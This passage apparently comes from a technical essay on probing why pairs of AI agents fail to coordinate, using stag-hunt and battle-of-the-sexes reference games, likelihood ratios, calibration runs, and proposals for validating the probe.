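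| Stag hunt, Burton and colleagues | 52% | 34% | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| The agents in the example | 60% | 40% | 12 (observed) | 8 (observed) |

With the 1992 rates for the stag hunt and the 1989 rates for the battle of the sexes, the agents' result favours the battle of the sexes by about 78 to 1. With the rates from Burton and colleagues for the stag hunt instead, the same result favours the stag hunt by about 110,000 to 1.

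The 78 to 1 ratio favours the battle of the sexes, but only as the less bad of two very poor explanations. Taken alone, the one-way runs favour the 1992 stag hunt by about 55,000 to 1, and the two-way runs favour the battle of the sexes by about 4.3 million to 1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 78. If the agents succeeded 95% of the time with one-way messages, as in the battle of the sexes, they would get 12 or fewer successes in 20 runs only about three times in a million.

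Comparing the 1989 rates with the best-fitting rates would have revealed this. The best-fitting rates are the observed ones, 60% and 40%, and they make the result about 167,000 times more probable than the 1989 rates do. Some advantage is inevitable because the operator picked these rates to match the data, but an advantage this large means that the 1989 rates do not describe these agents. The best-fitting rates make the result at most 1.5 times as probable as the rates from Burton and colleagues do.

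The difference between 12 and 8 successes is weak evidence by itself. The protocol contrast is +20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 30, so the true contrast could easily be zero or negative. The very large likelihood ratios come from comparing each success rate with a fixed reference, so their reliability depends on how accurate those references are.

To get the probability of a diagnosis, the operator also has to combine the likelihood ratio with what was already known. If lack of confidence had caused ten times as many past failures as conflict, a ratio of 78 to 1 in favor of conflict would give odds of only about 8 to 1.

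### Reference rates from the agents themselves

Adding two more experiments shows how much the answer depends on calibration, the choice of reference rates. Each cell shows which game the same result favours, and by how much.

| Stag hunt rates | Against the 1989 battle of the sexes (95%, 55%) | Against Cabrales and colleagues (69%, 63%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (53%, 91%) | Battle of the sexes, 78 to 1 | Battle of the sexes, 1 million to 1 |
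| Burton and colleagues (52%, 34%) | Stag hunt, 110,000 to 1 | Stag hunt, 8 to 1 |
| Agranov, equal payoffs (90%, 51%) | Stag hunt, 200 to 1 | Battle of the sexes, 66 to 1 |

Human results are not a good basis for choosing between these cells, so the operator needs reference rates from the agents under test. The agents should play a stag hunt and a battle of the sexes with known payoffs, using the same message format, settings and number of rounds as the failed task. It would be sensible to run several versions of each game, varying the risk in the stag hunt and the degree of conflict in the battle of the sexes.

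The reference games should also be worded like the failed task. Hayler and colleagues changed "light on" and "light off" to a red and a blue light, and separately translated the game into German. Several models played differently even though the payoffs stayed the same. Reference rates may not carry over to a new model either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and more reasoning made some models play this game better and others worse.

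Even then, the operator will know the reference rates only roughly. Suppose the agents succeed in 18 of 20 reference runs of the battle of the sexes with one-way messages. The estimate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it were exactly 90%, the chance of getting 12 successes in the next 20 runs would be about 0.04%. If we instead assume that every rate was equally plausible at the start, and average over them weighted by how well they fit the reference runs, the chance is about 1.4%, or 40 times as high. An operator who treats a rough estimate as exact can therefore draw a strong conclusion from very little evidence.

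Calibration may also show that the probe cannot work for a particular pair of agents. Suppose they coordinated in 95% of runs with one-way messages and 55% with two-way messages in the battle of the sexes, and in 90% and 51% in the stag hunt. The operator would then need about 150 runs in each condition, on average, to favour the right game by 20 to 1. With the 1989 and 1992 rates, four runs in each condition would be enough.

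Knowing the payoffs in a reference game does not guarantee that we know the agents' aims, since they may not pursue points there any more faithfully than in the original task. We can check by letting each agent choose the joint outcome alone. If an agent turns down the outcome that gives it the most points, it does not have the aim that the payoffs were meant to give it.

### Independent trials

The calculation assumes that each run is an independent trial with the same chance of success. Economists also have to account for trials that are not independent. Cabrales and colleagues recorded 480 plays in each condition but counted only six independent observations, one for each group of eight participants, because participants met one another repeatedly within their group.

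Runs with AI agents can depend on each other even if no agent remembers anything. A model that gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt will produce 20 copies of one result. If the 20 runs in the example contain only as much information as five independent ones, the 78 to 1 falls to about 3 to 1, and the 110,000 to 1 to about 18 to 1.

Changing the random seed helps only if the model's replies vary. It is better to create many versions of the task, with different file names, details and orders of options, and to count versions rather than repeated runs. Even independent runs leave wide margins of error when there are so few. GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25% of Hasan and BusiReddyGari's 20 runs with simultaneous actions, but the 95% interval ran from 11% to 47% and overlapped with the interval for a program that acted at random.

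### Identical agents that send identical messages

Two copies of a model may write the same message, so they agree if both write "format A" but clash if both write "I will keep my own format". The same pair could succeed in almost all two-way runs or almost none, depending on which message they write, even if their aims don't change.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, studied copies of 13 models that could not communicate but knew that their partner was the same model. On their scale, 0 is the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt, where they had to make the same choice. Several small models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in games that required different choices, and Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes. The more advanced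 Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better.

Telling the agents that they are identical can make coordination worse. When Hayler and colleagues did this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. It relied on the light, as if its copy would default to the same convention, but the copies did not interpret the light consistently.

More randomness is also only a partial remedy. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that it sometimes led identical agents to choose different targets when they needed to, but it also led agents to choose different targets when they needed the same one.

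The operator can instead run the probe with both pairs of copies and pairs of different models, and calibrate each kind separately. If only the copies fail, their similarity is probably the cause. But mixed pairs can fail for other reasons. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself in the cat and dog game because both copies used "on" to mean cat, but this convention did not help it with other models.

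If a system runs on identical copies in practice, their failure to coordinate is still a real problem, and a tie-breaker may fix it. But the failure doesn't show that the copies have conflicting aims.

### Agents that speak or act in turn

Software often runs one agent after another. If the second agent sees the first one's message before writing its own, the agents are taking turns rather than sending messages simultaneously. This should raise the success rate of two-way messages in the battle of the sexes and bring it closer to that of one-way messages, making a failure caused by conflicting preferences look as if it had another cause.

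Acting in turn can also solve the problem without any messages. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari let only one agent act at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from getting stuck in 90% of runs to getting stuck in none. This did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of runs when agents acted in turn, mostly because the agents kept waiting.

To prevent both problems, the program should hold back all messages until every agent has written one, as Lorè and colleagues did, and then hold back all actions in the same way. The operator should check the saved prompts to confirm that this worked. If the agents normally speak in turn, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the operator can add turn-taking as a separate condition with its own reference rates.

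### A trained habit of yielding

Developers train many AI models to be helpful and agreeable, which could distort the probe in both games. In a battle of the sexes, two such agents may both give way in a two-way exchange. With a one-way message, the sender may announce that it will give way, and the pair then coordinates on the receiver's favourite outcome. One-way messages would succeed more often than two-way messages, as is usual in this game, even though neither agent is holding out for its own favourite outcome.

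In a stag hunt, one-way messages would be very successful if the receiver followed every message. The operator might then mistake a lack of confidence for a conflict, or conclude that a single message had reassured the receiver when the receiver had only obeyed it.

To fix this, the operator can record which outcome the pair reached, as well as whether it succeeded, and add a scripted partner that makes bad proposals. In a stag hunt, the script could announce "hare" or suggest something that leaves both worse off. If an agent accepts bad proposals as readily as good ones, its success with one-way messages is evidence of compliance and says little about its confidence. The operator can then repeat the test after telling the agent to follow a message only when doing so serves its own goal.

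### Bias towards the first-named player

Agents may favour whichever player or option the prompt lists first. In an example from Sinishaw and colleagues, two agents both choose option A without communicating and earn 3 and 2, while the mixed equilibrium would give them 1.2 each. If A always comes first and is always Player 1's favourite, a shared habit of picking the first option looks like skilful coordination.

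The same bias could distort the worked example. The average would be 60% whether the 12 successes were split 6 and 6 between the two senders, or 10 came with the first agent as the sender and 2 with the second. A 10 to 2 split would suggest that the agents already treated the first-named player as the winner, so a message from the other player only made coordination harder.

Sinishaw and colleagues deal with this by rotating the labels, and Affonso included a second battle of the sexes with the two players' payoffs swapped. Hayler and colleagues have each pair of agents play in both positions and average the scores. The operator should do the same, but look at the results for each position before averaging them. The environment can also favour one player. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's simulation, when two agents reached for the same fork, the one with the lower number always got it.

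### Roles that work without any message

The 1993 outside-option experiment suggests that the role of sender may be enough to settle who gives way, even without a message. The operator can test this by telling both agents that one of them is "the sender" but allowing no messages. If they succeed as often as with a real message, the role was sufficient, whereas a success rate no better than without messages or labels would mean that the announcement made the difference.

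This extra condition could also help distinguish the two games when their success rates are similar. A silent label gives two agents a way to decide who yields, but it gives a stag hunter no reason to expect that the partner will hunt stag too. If the label alone is enough for the agents to coordinate, they probably needed a tie-breaker.

A failed test would be less informative, because agents do not always use a label. Yuan and colleagues named one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" in a task where the two had to pick different targets. With randomness switched off, the pair never completed it, with or without the labels. They then told agents to use their roles and what they could see of the task to work out who should do what. Across all the tasks in their main test, agents given these instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time without any messages, compared with 71.1% when agents tried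 to predict each other. The silent label should therefore come with the same instructions as the real one-way message, with no added advice on how to use it.

### What a validation would require

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a test of AI agents must be shown to measure what it is meant to measure, give consistent results and match what happens in real use. They list several reasons why agents fail together, including mixed motives, wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want, a tendency to conform, and weaknesses that similar models share. The probe has to distinguish these causes, because it is possible to mistake conformity for reassurance, or similarity between models for conflict.

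To validate the probe, researchers would first create failures with known causes. They could give some pairs privately conflicting goals, make cooperation risky for others, and introduce faults unrelated to coordination, such as a tool that drops the last action. Another team would then run the probe without knowing which problem each pair had. That team should set its rules for each diagnosis in advance and test them on models and tasks it had not used for calibration. The probe would be worth using only if it outperformed simpler methods, such as reading the logs or always guessing the most common cause.

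In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had three people examine each of 200 failed discussions between AI agents. The annotators first described the problem in their own words, without seeing the researchers' categories, and about 93% of the errors they described fitted one of the detailed categories. The researchers also changed one feature of the system at a time and compared results on the same questions.

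Their most useful precaution was to examine 500 successful discussions too, 91% of which contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successes and failures, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failures and only 8% of successes. The same check matters for the probe because two agents may both insist just as often in successful runs as in failed ones, in which case the clash probably did not cause the failures.

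The most practical way to test the diagnosis is to see whether it leads to a repair that works. If the probe indicates a conflict over who gives way, a fixed rule for who does so should help the agents coordinate, while a guarantee against losses from acting alone should help much less. If it indicates a lack of confidence, the guarantee should work and the rule should not. Researchers could try both repairs on every pair, whatever the diagnosis, and count how often the probe's diagnosis matched the repair that worked better.
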